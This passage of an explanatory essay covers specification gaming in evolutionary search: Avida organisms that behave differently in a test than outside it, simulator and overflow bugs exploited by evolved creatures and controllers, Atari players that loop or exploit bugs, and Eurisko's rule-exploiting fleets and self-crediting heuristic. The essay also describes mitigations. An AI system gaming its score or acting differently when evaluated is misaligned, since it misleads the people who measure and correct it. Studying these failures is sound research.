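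Many other mutants must have improved without this protection, and the test deleted them, leaving only the few whose improvement did not show in it. No organism needed any representation of Ofria or of the test, because the deletions selected for organisms that behaved differently in the test than outside it. This also fits the delay before rates began to rise, since the first of the two mutations had to occur by chance.

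Ofria next drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the inputs in the main population, so that an organism could no longer tell the two environments apart. This helped, but replication rates still rose. The organisms now performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time. A program could do this without generating its own random numbers, for instance by performing a task only when one of the random inputs was odd.

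Suppose a mutant performs a task with probability p. It passes the test only if it doesn't perform the task there, which has probability 1 − p, and afterwards it gains the extra speed with probability p. The chance of both passing and then benefiting is p(1 − p). This is zero at p = 0, where the mutant gains nothing, and at p = 1, where it never passes, and it is highest at one half, the example that Lehman and colleagues give. The real benefit was probably larger. The system tested each mutant only once, when the mutation occurred, so an organism that passed could leave any number of exact copies that were never tested.

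The fix that finally worked eliminated the separate test. Ofria tracked replication rates along each line of descent in the population itself, and during the run the system removed any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. Halting on particular numbers no longer helped, because there was no test environment in which to halt. An organism that performed a task only half the time could still survive when it skipped the task, but it then gained no speed. When it did perform the task, the system could detect it from its replication rate.

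## Errors in simulators, software and hardware that evolution uses

Evolution can exploit errors in a simulator even when the score measures the right thing. Karl Sims scored his swimming creatures on their speed through simulated water, a fair measure of swimming, but some reached impossible speeds by rapidly twitching small parts of their bodies. Lehman and colleagues trace the fault to the simple Euler method that his simulator first used to turn forces into motion. The method worked well for ordinary strokes, but during very fast movements its errors added up and gave the creatures energy that their muscles had not supplied.

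### How a time step can create energy

A weight on a frictionless spring shows where this energy comes from. Let x be the weight's distance from its rest position and v its velocity. The spring accelerates it by −ω²x, where ω is larger for a faster oscillation. At each time step Δt, the simple Euler method computes:

- new x = x + vΔt
- new v = v − ω²xΔt

The weight's energy is proportional to v² + ω²x², where the first term comes from its motion and the second from the stretched spring. Putting the new values into this expression gives

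(v − ω²xΔt)² + ω²(x + vΔt)² = (1 + (ωΔt)²)(v² + ω²x²)

because the terms that contain both x and v cancel. A real frictionless spring would keep its energy constant, but here every step multiplies it by 1 + (ωΔt)². If ωΔt = 0.5, each step adds 25 per cent. Ten steps then multiply the energy about ninefold, before the weight has completed even one full swing.

The formula suggests why Sims's swimmers twitched, though it cannot predict their speed, because they had muscles and the water slowed them down. Doubling the speed of an oscillation quadruples the energy it gains per step, so a fast twitch gains much more than a slow stroke. Muscle strength in Sims's system depended on a block's cross-section, whereas mass depends on volume, so small blocks had more force for their weight and could change direction faster. The energy gained from twitching presumably let them push harder against the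 water.

Shortening the time step reduces the error without removing it. In IPPP's *Harmonic motion*, a course page from Durham University, Frank Krauss and Daniel Maitre simulate a pendulum one metre long with steps of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 seconds. Over ten seconds, the formula above gives an energy gain of about 11,600-fold for the longest step, 2.7-fold for the middle one and 10 per cent for the shortest. Evolution can also offset a shorter step by producing faster movements. The energy grows at a rate of roughly ω²Δt, so a limb that twitches ten times as fast cancels out a hundredfold cut in the step, provided its muscles are strong enough.

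Krauss and Maitre recommend changing the method slightly, so that the program computes the new velocity first and uses it to compute the new position. The energy errors then cancel over each full swing. The DART simulator uses this order. The simulator that Sims described in 1994 calculated the forces several times within each step and shortened the step when the estimated error grew.

Sims's jumping creatures needed a separate fix. When a creature knocked two corners of its own body together in a certain way, an error in the collision code threw it into the air, and a better integration method would not necessarily have prevented this. Sims warned that evolving creatures would inevitably find any energy leak, even one caused by rounding. He thought evolution was a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator, though not the most practical one.

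### Robots that shed their cells

Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013), in *Unshackling Evolution*, evolved robots made of up to 1,000 small soft cubes. Some cubes acted as muscles, swelling and shrinking by 20 per cent in a steady rhythm, while others were passive and either soft or stiff. A robot's basic score was the distance its centre of mass moved during ten muscle cycles. Each version of the experiment had 35 runs of 1,000 generations with 30 robots each, or about a million simulations, so the simulator had to be fast.

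According to Lehman and colleagues, the simulator saved computation by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, on the assumption that they were more stable. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which gave them long time steps. During a long step, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the contact. The simulator then pushed them out with a strong upward force, which made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

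The extra energy came from the way the floor pushed back, which was similar to a spring. When a real foot lands on a spring, it slows down as it compresses the spring, so the spring can return only the energy that the foot has lost. A simulated cell falling at speed v may be just above the floor at one step and at a depth of almost vΔt at the next, without having slowed at all. The floor then pushes it out with energy that the cell never gave up. As a share of the cell's energy of motion, this surplus is at most

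½k(vΔt)² ÷ ½mv² = kΔt²/m = (ωΔt)²

where k is the stiffness of the floor, m is the mass of the cell, and ω = √(k/m) describes how fast the cell would bounce on it. This is the same expression as in the spring example, although the error occurs at the moment of contact.

In *Dynamic Simulation of Soft Multimaterial 3D-Printed Objects*, Hiller and Lipson (2014) describe VoxCAD, the simulator used for these robots. A very stiff floor would have forced them to use very short time steps, so they made the floor only as stiff as the cube touching it. They acknowledge that cubes can sink significantly into the floor in some cases, but consider the overall behaviour appropriate. This compromise is reasonable for testing a few designs but riskier in a search through a million, which can single out the few that benefit from the flaw.

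VoxCAD's published rule for the time step is stricter than the one in the anecdote. It requires Δt to be less than 1/(2πω), where ω is the highest natural frequency of any bond between two cubes, regardless of the number of cells. This keeps ωΔt below about 0.16. If the floor is no stiffer than the bonds, a cell then gains at most about 2.5 per cent in energy as it enters the floor, which moderate damping could absorb. The vibrating robots probably ran under a cruder rule, or with too little damping at the floor. Cheney's team dealt with both possibilities by increasing the damping on contact and changing how the simulator calculated the step. They also raised the minimum size of a robot.

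### Numbers too large to handle

Ordinary software faults can be as useful to evolution as physics errors. In 1997 Robert Feldt used genetic programming to write control software for a system that brings aircraft to a halt when they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums to stop the aircraft quickly but smoothly. Feldt (1998) investigated whether evolution could produce many versions of a program that failed in different situations, so that together they would be more reliable than any one of them. He produced eighty programs and tested them on 10,000 cases.

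Feldt had expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the simulator and found that a force calculation was overflowing. Computers often store a number in a fixed amount of space. A 16-bit counter, for example, can hold values up to 65,535, and adding one more returns it to zero. The evolved programs braked so violently that the calculated force exceeded its limit, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. The programs then received a perfect score because zero force meant no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

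The overflow may also explain why the solutions came so early. A program has to respond correctly to the aircraft's motion to brake gently and at the right time, but even a crude program can produce enormous pressure. Some of the first random programs may already have braked hard enough to cause the overflow.

Large numbers also explain how an evolved tic-tac-toe player crashed its rivals in a 1997 tournament. The tournament was part of Risto Miikkulainen's graduate course at the University of Texas at Austin, and students' programs tried to get five in a row on a board with no edges. The evolved player was a neural network whose output units set a move's coordinates with an exponential function, so a modest increase in a unit's input could place the move very far away. An input of 10 gives a coordinate of about 22,000. The rivals enlarged their boards to include each distant move. A rival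 that stored the board as a square grid reaching that far in both directions, with one byte per position, would have needed almost 500 megabytes, far more than an ordinary computer had in 1997. A program that stored only the occupied positions would have needed almost no extra memory.

### Worlds that are wrong in unfamiliar places

A simulator may be accurate in every situation its designers have tried and still fail in others. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, hoping to find a new structure similar to the buckyball, a hollow carbon molecule. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The algorithm lowered the energy by putting all the atoms at the same point, which is physically impossible. The physicists patched the model, then ended the collaboration when the next search found low-energy arrangements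 that violated another physical law.

Evolution exploits bugs in video games too. In NERO, a game released in 2005, robots evolve while the player trains them. Players are encouraged to put up walls so that the robots learn to walk around obstacles. During development, the robots consistently evolved a wiggle that let them climb straight up the walls because of a little-known bug in the Torque game engine. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots walked around the walls. Evolution also used an unknown bug in the Atari game Q\*bert. Reinforcement learning agents later found similar bugs while playing hide-and-seek in a physics simulator.

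The difficulty is greater when the simulator is itself a neural network trained on examples. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built such a simulator for a scenario in the computer game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average above 750 counts as solving the task.

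Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 games played with random moves. One network learned to compress each screen image into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next set of numbers and whether the player would die. Together, the two networks could simulate the game. Ha and Schmidhuber then evolved a small controller with 1,088 weights entirely inside this learned simulation, using CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that adapts its random noise to the directions that have worked well.

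In early experiments, the controller sometimes moved in a way that kept the monsters from firing for a whole game. When a fireball began to form, the controller could make it disappear by moving in a particular way. Neither trick works in Doom. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that the controller reached situations unlike those in the recorded games, and that the model's predictions were wrong in those situations. The controller also received the model's internal memory as an input, which made the model's errors easier to exploit. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the internal state of the game engine.

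To make the exploit harder, Ha and Schmidhuber added randomness. The model predicts a range of possible next moments and picks one at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely ones. If the model gives a monster a 20 per cent chance of firing, a temperature of 1 leaves that chance unchanged. Under the usual formula, a temperature of 0.1 reduces it to about one in a million, while 1.15 raises it to 23 per cent. They trained controllers at five temperatures and then tested them in 100 games of the real Doom scenario.

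| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random player | none | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers were almost perfect in the learned game and no better than random play in the real one. At least part of this gap came from the learned game itself. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, so even a motionless player would have survived. Evolution therefore could not use the score to select better controllers. In the early experiments, by contrast, the controllers suppressed the fireballs through their own evolved movements.

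At a temperature of 1.15, the controller did better in the real game than in the learned one, which the added randomness made harder. It also beat the best entry on a public leaderboard, which averaged 820. Raising the temperature to 1.30 lowered the average, though the results varied less from game to game. The spreads in the table do not measure how much a second training run would have differed, so 1.15 may not be the best setting in general, but the failure at low temperatures is far too large to be due to chance.

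### Circuits that used the laboratory

Testing candidates on physical hardware avoids simulation errors, but it lets other things in the room affect the results. Adrian Thompson evolved circuits on a reconfigurable chip, which lets software change its internal connections. He wanted a circuit that could tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one, and after 5,000 generations he had one that did so perfectly.

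The circuit worked only at the laboratory's temperature and depended on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. Thompson also switched off the parts that were not connected to the main circuit, expecting no effect, but the circuit's performance fell. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to subtle electromagnetic coupling between components, though the test alone does not establish the mechanism.

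Lehman and colleagues discuss Thompson's work alongside unexpected but valid solutions, and his circuit did what he asked. A manufacturer would judge it differently, because a product has to work on thousands of slightly different chips, in cold and warm rooms. Thompson's score measured performance on one chip in one place, so it didn't penalize circuits for depending on that chip or location.

In 2002, Bird and Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular wave, but got a different kind of device, as Dharna and colleagues recount. The oscillator was meant to run at 25,000 cycles per second. They used a board of programmable switches that connected components such as transistors. They left out capacitors, which store charge and normally help set the timing of such a circuit, to see whether evolution could use some other physical property instead.

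Bird and Layzell rewarded circuits for producing any signal at all, matching the target frequency, and keeping the frequency steady. They rewarded even weak noise so that evolution would have something to improve. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency was fluctuating rapidly. The circuit was a radio receiver that used the metal tracks on the circuit board as an antenna and amplified radio waves from nearby computers.

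This exploit depended on both a flawed score and an unshielded board. The algorithm measured each signal for only two milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency, and some radio signals stayed steady for that long. The score also rewarded any output, which favoured amplifiers early on, and an amplifier needs only a suitable antenna to pick up a signal. A longer measurement might have exposed the fluctuations in the radio signals. Shielding the board would have removed the radio waves, but the score would still have rewarded a briefly steady signal from any other source.

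### Repairs and their limits

Cheney's team and the developers of NERO repaired their simulators after seeing an exploit. This may be enough if the fault is isolated, but Punch's collaborators gave up after finding a second fault. Taylor and Massey describe a more general precaution in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*. They rebuilt Sims's system with a commercial physics engine and a time step of 0.05 seconds. Some creatures moved with forces too large for the engine to handle, and their bodies flew apart in random directions.

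Taylor and Massey scored creatures on the distance they moved, so an exploding body could have scored as an excellent swimmer. They counted the engine's warnings for each creature and stopped the test if there were too many. They also checked for impossibly high speeds. These safeguards can catch unforeseen faults, but only if the faults produce visible signs of instability. For example, an overflow that records a huge force as zero would pass a check for large forces.

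Using finer time steps for every test makes the search much slower. A typical run by Taylor and Massey, with 300 creatures and 50 to 100 generations, took four to eight hours on one computer, and halving the time step would have roughly doubled that. A faster option is to search with coarse steps and then retest the winners with fine ones. If a robot's speed drops sharply when the step shrinks, its gait probably depended on the coarse step. This test is more informative than watching a video, because bouncing is not suspicious in itself. For example, Cheney and colleagues describe a common type of robot, the Jitter, that moves by bouncing its back section up and down.

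Randomness works best against exploits that depend on exact conditions. In the 1990s the roboticist Nick Jakobi proposed "minimal simulations", which model only the features that a behaviour needs. They vary everything else at random from trial to trial, so a controller that relies on anything else will often fail. A simulator for a wall-following robot, for example, would have to model the distance to the wall reasonably well, but it could vary the wheel slip and the background light. The designer still has to decide which features matter, and evolution can still exploit errors in how the simulator models them.

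Random variation also has to lower an exploit's score enough that evolution stops favouring it. Suppose a normal gait always scores 1, while an exploit scores 10 when a flaw is present and 0 when it is absent. If the flaw appears in one trial out of five, the exploit averages 2 and still beats the normal gait. Scoring each robot by its worst trial would give the exploit 0, but it would also penalise a good robot for one unlucky trial. A good player could be penalised in the same way in Ha and Schmidhuber's game, where at higher temperatures the player sometimes died through bad luck alone.

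The most direct check is to test a candidate in the environment where it will have to work. Ha and Schmidhuber did this and found that an agent that scored 2,060 in their learned game scored only 196 in the real one. A circuit like Thompson's could be tested on several chips at several temperatures. But nobody could build and test the million or so robots that Cheney's team simulated, so this check usually has to wait until the end of the search. If every finalist relies on the same fault, the check reveals the problem but doesn't provide a better candidate.

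For learned simulators, Ha and Schmidhuber suggest repeatedly running the controller in the real environment, retraining the model on the data recorded there, and evolving the controller again. This improves the model in the situations that the controller reaches. One round was enough for their tasks, so they did not test how well repeated rounds remove exploits. When a finished video game has a bug, there is no more accurate environment to test against, because the buggy program is the real environment.

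### Looking for faults on purpose

Feldt (1999), in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, proposed using this fault-finding tendency by running genetic programming at the start of a software project, when developers still know little about the problem. The results could show them which inputs are difficult to handle, how each requirement affects the solutions, and which aims conflict. He tried this in a pilot experiment and used the results to question and prioritise the system's requirements.

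Lehman and colleagues report that the aircraft experiment also led to ideas about using evolution to test software, and that this work helped to establish the field of search-based software engineering. Such a test could evolve aircraft weights, landing speeds and brake pressures instead of control programs. It could score each combination by the difference between the force the simulator calculates and the result of a slower calculation that can handle larger numbers. Evolution would then favour the conditions in which the simulator is most wrong, and an overflow would show up as an enormous difference. A developer could fix the overflow before evolving any control software, although a search that found nothing would not prove the simulator free of faults.

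## Endless scoring loops and narrow winning strategies in games

A video game has a built-in score, so researchers do not have to write a fitness function. The Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, became a popular test for learning algorithms partly because it has hundreds of games with the same simple controls. Hausknecht, Lehman and colleagues (2014), in *A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing*, evolved neural networks for 61 of these games, with a separate search for each. Each search ran for 150 generations of 100 networks, or 15,000 games. A network's fitness was its score in one game, which ended when the network lost or after 50,000 frames (about thirteen minutes).

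The team compared four algorithms. Conventional neuroevolution (the simplest) and CMA-ES changed only the weights of a fixed network. NEAT could also add neurons and connections, while HyperNEAT evolved a small network that generated the weights of a much larger one. In 2014 their results were the best any learning algorithm had achieved on the Atari games. In Bowling, Kung Fu Master and Video Pinball, evolved players beat the highest human scores the team could find.

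### Loops that only the time limit ended

In Gopher, Elevator Action and Krull, evolved players found routines that could have earned points forever if not for the 50,000-frame limit.

The loop in Krull ran through several screens. The player earned an extra life by surviving a stage called the Widow of the Web, lost that life while crossing a desert, and arrived back at the web, where it could earn another. Each lap added points and left the number of lives unchanged. Hausknecht and colleagues suspect a flaw in the game's design, because most Atari games award extra lives at score thresholds that are increasingly far apart.

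Such thresholds would stop a loop of this kind. Suppose a lap earns 10,000 points and costs one life, and the game awards extra lives at 10,000, 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 points. After eight laps the player has lost eight lives and gained only four, so it will soon run out of lives. Krull instead awarded a life each time the player completed a stage, even if the player had completed that stage before.

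In Elevator Action, the player repeated a series of timed jumps and ducks to dodge bullets and defeat enemies. The team notes on a University of Texas at Austin video page that bullets sometimes touch the player and start its death animation without killing it. They wonder whether this is a bug, so the loop may depend as much on faulty code as on good timing.

The loop in Gopher is harder to call an exploit, because the evolved player was pursuing the object of the game, which is to protect carrots from a burrowing gopher. It defended its last carrot with quick reactions and hard shovel blows, though a person could hardly keep this up for long.

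A slow endless loop can score less than a faster strategy that would eventually fail, because play is limited to about 50,000 frames. A loop that earns g points every c frames earns about 50,000 × g/c in total. In Gopher, HyperNEAT's reported score was 6,252, while a planning algorithm that could try out moves in a copy of the game reached 20,560.

Other evolved players found a safe place and stayed there. In Kung Fu Master, where the player is supposed to advance through a building full of enemies, the best one sat still and hit whoever came within reach. It scored 99,800 points, compared with a human record of 65,130. In Beam Rider, where attacks come down fixed lanes, a player flicked the joystick left and right to hover between two lanes, where nothing could hit it, but it had to leave this position to shoot. All the evolved players scored below 2,000 in Beam Rider, compared with a human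 record of 23,020.

### Players that could not see the game

Hausknecht and colleagues also gave some networks random noise instead of the screen. At each time step, the network received a 16 by 21 grid of random values. The random number generator started from the same seed in every game, so the network received the same sequence of grids each time.

The Atari games in this experiment were deterministic. They always began in the same state, and the same actions always had the same results. The sequence of grids could therefore serve as a clock. A network that pressed left at the 40th grid and fired at the 41st would do so in every game, with the same results. Evolution could improve such a player by changing which grid triggered which action, until the network had in effect memorised a good routine.

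In 7 of the 61 games, an evolved player fed only noise scored higher than every evolved player that received information about the screen. In Video Pinball, NEAT scored 426,194 with noise and 253,986 with the positions of the objects on the screen. The human record in the comparison was 56,851, and a player that pressed buttons at random averaged 14,130.

Across all 61 games, NEAT and HyperNEAT did significantly better with object positions from the screen than with noise. But a high score in a deterministic game is not enough to tell whether a player responds to events or replays a routine. Hausknecht and colleagues included the noise-fed players partly to check that their other networks were doing more than memorising moves.

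### Two ways to score in Q\*bert

In 2018, Chrabaszcz and colleagues used their evolution strategy, with its 798 noisy copies per round, on much larger networks of about 1.7 million weights. They ran it three times on each of eight Atari games, using 400 processors for ten hours per run. They then tested each final network in 30 games. At the start of each game, the player did nothing for a random number of time steps, up to 30.

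In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours while avoiding enemies. One evolved player collected some points and then, instead of finishing the level, waited until an enemy was right beside it and jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died too. The player lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for a new one, so it could keep repeating the cycle. This exploited the balance between the points for killing an enemy and the points needed for a new life, and the game's code seems to have worked as its programmers intended.

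Another player exploited a bug by completing the first level and then jumping from cube to cube in a way that looked random. The game did not move on to the second level, the cubes began to blink, and the player scored nearly a million points before the time limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why this happened.

The bug worked in only 8 of the 30 test games, and the same trained network scored low in the other 22. Its average score was 263,242 with a standard deviation of 433,050, which is consistent with scores of about 970,000 when the bug worked and several thousand when it did not. The published video shows only one of the successful games.

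The three runs also differed greatly from one another in Q\*bert and other games. The table gives each run's average score and standard deviation over its 30 test games.

| Game | Best run | Middle run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 263,242 ± 433,050 | 16,673 ± 6 | 5,137 ± 4,094 |
| Breakout | 106 ± 158 | 80 ± 143 | 13 ± 18 |
| Pong | 21 ± 0 | 11 ± 18 | −10 ± 19 |
| Seaquest | 2,850 ± 599 | 1,203 ± 27 | 947 ± 275 |
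| Space Invaders | 2,186 ± 1,279 | 1,685 ± 649 | 1,648 ± 295 |

Only one of the three Q\*bert runs reached the million-point bug. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also ran their own version of Salimans and colleagues' evolution strategy three times, and its best Q\*bert run averaged 12,775 points. Three runs of each algorithm are too few to estimate how often either would find the bug, but training on this game does not always lead to it.

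Most runs in Seaquest settled on a much poorer routine, in which the submarine dived to the bottom of the sea and fired left and right until it ran out of oxygen. In the racing game Enduro, the player's car kept to the middle of the road and accelerated, occasionally bouncing off a car in front. These strategies scored far more than random play, but they were local optima rather than exploits.

The players in Alien and Space Invaders were more selective about which points they pursued. In Alien, one player picked up an item that made it invincible, then went to where new enemies appeared to collect the reward for each. It could not tell when its invincibility ran out. In Space Invaders, the best player hit every mother ship, a valuable target that occasionally crosses the top of the screen. Reinforcement learning researchers sometimes cap each reward during training, which reduces the extra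 reward for hitting such targets, but Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not cap the scores.

### Programs short enough to read

Networks with a million weights are difficult to interpret, so researchers explain these strategies mainly by watching them. In *Evolving simple programs for playing Atari games*, Wilson, Luga and colleagues (2018) evolved players whose workings they could read. They used Cartesian genetic programming, in which the genome describes a row of simple functions and the connections between them. Their genomes had 40 functions. The program receives the red, green and blue parts of the screen as three grids of numbers, computes one output for each joystick action, and performs the action with the highest output. Usually only a few of the functions affect the outputs, so a person reading the program can ignore the rest.

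An evolved program for Kung Fu Master alternates between a crouching punch and a sideways step. It usually chooses the punch based on the average value of one colour across the screen, which contains no information about where the enemies are. Crouching avoids about half the bullets, and the punch defeats the enemies that come close. The evolved players averaged 57,400 points, against 22,736 for a professional games tester. One of the researchers tried the crouching punch by hand and scored better than when playing normally.

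An early program for Centipede ignored the screen. Its only active output was the one for moving down and left while firing, so it held that action for the whole game. This took it to the bottom left corner, which most enemies do not reach, and it kept shooting from there. Programs from later in the search used the screen to dodge an approaching enemy, but most returned to the corner afterwards.

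A fixed routine was not enough in Boxing, where the evolved player had to locate its opponent, advance with a series of jabs and trap it against the ropes. The program that did this was longer and made real use of the screen. The same algorithm, with the same 40 functions, could therefore also produce a responsive player.

Wilson and colleagues found the simplicity of some winning strategies "disconcerting", since a player that fires constantly from a corner hardly seems to have learned the game. In Centipede, this strategy is a good way to get a high score, but it is an exploit when the game is used to measure how well an algorithm learns to interpret images.

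### Random starts and sticky actions

Researchers have tried several ways to distinguish players that respond to the game from those that repeat a memorised routine. Chrabaszcz and colleagues, for example, used random starts. An enemy may then be in a different place when the routine begins, so moves timed for one start can fail from another.

This test is weak because everything after the start remains deterministic. A player can learn a separate routine for each of the 31 possible delays, and in some games the delay makes no difference. After the equivalent of one hour of training, the three Q\*bert players of Chrabaszcz and colleagues scored 8,000, 6,625 and 5,850 points respectively in every one of 30 test games, so the random starts evidently did not change the outcome.

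Machado, Bellemare and colleagues proposed a stronger test, called sticky actions, in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017). At every time step, the game has a 25 per cent chance of ignoring the player's new choice and repeating the previous action.

A routine that depends on timing soon goes wrong under this rule. If it changes action n times, the chance that every change happens on time is 0.75ⁿ, which is about 6 per cent for ten changes and 0.3 per cent for twenty. A player that watches the screen can notice the delay and adjust.

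To test their rule, Machado and colleagues used an algorithm they call the Brute, which relies entirely on determinism. It records each sequence of actions it tries and its score, then replays the best one with an occasional random change. In an earlier comparison, it had beaten the best learning algorithm of the time on 45 of 55 Atari games. They ran both the Brute and DQN with and without sticky actions. DQN is a reinforcement learning algorithm that chooses its actions from the screen. The last column gives the scores Hausknecht and colleagues had reported for random play.

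| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 | 315 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 | 415 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 | 114 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 | 157 |

With sticky actions, which stop a game from responding in exactly the same way each time, the Brute did about as well as random play, while DQN's scores fell little or not at all. Without them, the Brute had scored twice as high as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders.

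Machado and colleagues describe a similar effect in evolved networks. In a 2015 experiment by Hausknecht and Stone, networks evolved in deterministic games did much worse under mild randomness. Networks evolved with some randomness scored lower in the deterministic games but held up better when conditions varied. Adding randomness only at the end can therefore reveal a memorised routine, and using it during the search favours networks that don't rely on one. *First return, then explore* (2020) adds that sticky actions should not put human-level scores out of reach, because the games were made for human players, who can't time their actions perfectly either.

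However, sticky actions only detect dependence on exact timing, and a program can ignore the screen without depending on timing. The Centipede program that always moves down and left while firing is unaffected, because its previous action is always the same as its new one. Wilson and colleagues evolved their programs under a similar rule, which repeated the previous action with a probability of 25 per cent, and the crouching punch and the safe corner both did well.

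The Q\*bert bug probably depends on timing, since it failed from most of the random starts. Machado and colleagues had already warned in 2017 that random starts leave room for bugs that need a perfectly timed sequence of actions. They gave Q\*bert as an example and credited the information to another researcher, Ziyu Wang. They don't describe the bug, so it may not be the one that Chrabaszcz and colleagues published the following year. Either way, the evolution strategy may not have been the first algorithm to exploit a bug in the game.

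### Eurisko's fleets

The most famous early case of a computer finding a narrow winning strategy comes from Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron, a game played on paper. Following more than a hundred pages of rules, each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships, and the fleets then fight. Douglas Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes how his program of the same name designed the fleets that won a national tournament in 1981 and again in 1982. Many later accounts leave out how much Lenat contributed.

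Lenat gave Eurisko 146 concepts from the game, such as armour and agility, and a conventional fleet of twenty large ships, each with one huge gun. The game's designers had calculated from a mathematical model that about twenty giant ships would be best. Eurisko changed the number, size and weapons of the ships at random, simulated a battle between two fleets, and kept the better design. Up to this point it worked like a simple evolutionary algorithm.

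Eurisko then compared the winning fleet with the losing one and proposed general rules that could explain the difference, such as "more armour is better". It checked these rules, which Lenat calls heuristics, against earlier battles and used those that passed to guide later changes. Eurisko could also modify its heuristics, so its search method evolved along with the fleets.

Johnson (1984), who interviewed Lenat, reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that the program simulated about 10,000 battles. Lenat let it run overnight on one or more computers, and each morning he removed heuristics he considered wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the victory and Eurisko 40%, and wrote that neither could have won alone. Eurisko found the unusual designs, but an unguided search might have wasted far more time on bad rules.

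Eurisko's winning fleet in 1981 had 96 ships, close to the limit of 100. Seventy-five were slow, heavily armoured ships with many small missile weapons. A typical opponent had about twenty ships, most of which destroyed one of Eurisko's ships in each exchange of fire.

| Exchanges of fire | Eurisko's ships | Opponent's ships |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 20 |
| 1 | 81 | 15 |
| 2 | 70 | 11 |
| 4 | 46 | 1 |
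| 5 | not stated | 0 |

A gun that can destroy any ship with one shot is a poor investment against 96 cheap ships, because each shot destroys only one. Each ship that Eurisko sank, however, removed a twentieth of the opponent's firepower. Most opponents after the first resigned within two exchanges, and one resigned before anyone fired.

Other features of the fleet exploited details in the rules. A hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100 and 82 became 10. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Most ships also carried a single laser that was useless in combat but could, under the damage rules, absorb a hit in place of something more valuable.

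Eurisko discovered its strangest ship, a tiny and very agile lifeboat, by accident. In one simulated battle, an otherwise terrible fleet could not lose because its last survivor, the lifeboat, was impossible to hit. The rules let damaged ships withdraw for repairs while another ship stayed in front, so a losing player could leave the lifeboat there, repair the rest of the fleet and start again as often as necessary. Eurisko also designed a ship whose only purpose was to destroy enemy lifeboats.

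The lifeboat never had to fight in the tournament. In the final, Lenat explained the trick to his opponent, who did some calculations and surrendered. The opponent's own fleet was a less extreme version of Eurisko's, with heavily armoured ships that had few large weapons, so at least one human player had found much of the same strategy without Eurisko.

Some retellings describe the ships of 1981 as lightly armoured, which contradicts Lenat's account. The main ships were not tiny either, according to a fleet listing reproduced in Hobby Pages' *Note to Self* (2025), a wargaming blog. They weigh 11,100 tons each and have hulls made from hollowed-out asteroids, a cheap form of armour. The blog also records two other national tournaments for the game in 1981, with different winners and no play-off between them. Lenat's claim that Eurisko became the top-ranked player in the United States is therefore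 based on one of three national tournaments that year.

The organisers changed the rules for 1982, banning repairs during battle among other things, and Lenat told Johnson that they announced the final version only a week or so before the tournament. Eurisko no longer had time to start from scratch, but many of its general heuristics still applied. One was to choose a value just short of the most extreme allowed. The new fleet consisted mainly of very fast ships with no armour, almost the reverse of the previous year's, and it also won. According to a popular story, Eurisko won in 1982 by sinking its own damaged ships to keep the fleet fast, but Lenat's account of the tournament, published the next year, does not mention this.

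Lenat was looking forward to the 1983 tournament when he wrote his paper. He later told Johnson that the organisers had asked him to stay away and had threatened to end the tournaments if Eurisko won again. Lenat wrote that Eurisko had found loopholes and odd interactions between rules, and that little of this was likely to apply to real ships.

Eurisko also exploited its own scoring system. It rated the worth of each heuristic and recorded which heuristic had created each concept. During one run, Lenat noticed that the worth of a new heuristic kept rising, which suggested an important discovery. Johnson reports that the heuristic did nothing useful. It searched for the most valuable new concepts and listed itself as their creator, so it received credit for other heuristics' work.

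### Build orders in StarCraft II

Evolution Chamber, a free program from 2010, searched for strong openings in the strategy game StarCraft II. In the first minutes of a game, players gather resources and choose a build order, the sequence in which they produce workers, buildings and soldiers. Producing a worker uses resources immediately, but the worker gathers more over time, so producing soldiers as early as possible does not always give the largest army a few minutes later.

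Users of Evolution Chamber chose a target, such as a certain number of units for the insect-like Zerg, one of the game's three sides. The program then evolved build orders in a simplified simulation of the game's economy, favouring those that reached the target sooner. It became known for an early attack with seven roaches, a sturdy Zerg soldier. Human players took up the attack that autumn.

This was a narrow strategy, but the search did what its user had asked. The simulation contained no enemy, so the score measured only how quickly the army was ready. People had to play the game to find out whether seven early roaches would win, because that depended on what the opponent was doing. An opponent who expected the attack could prepare for it.

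### Looking for easy goals in FIFA 99

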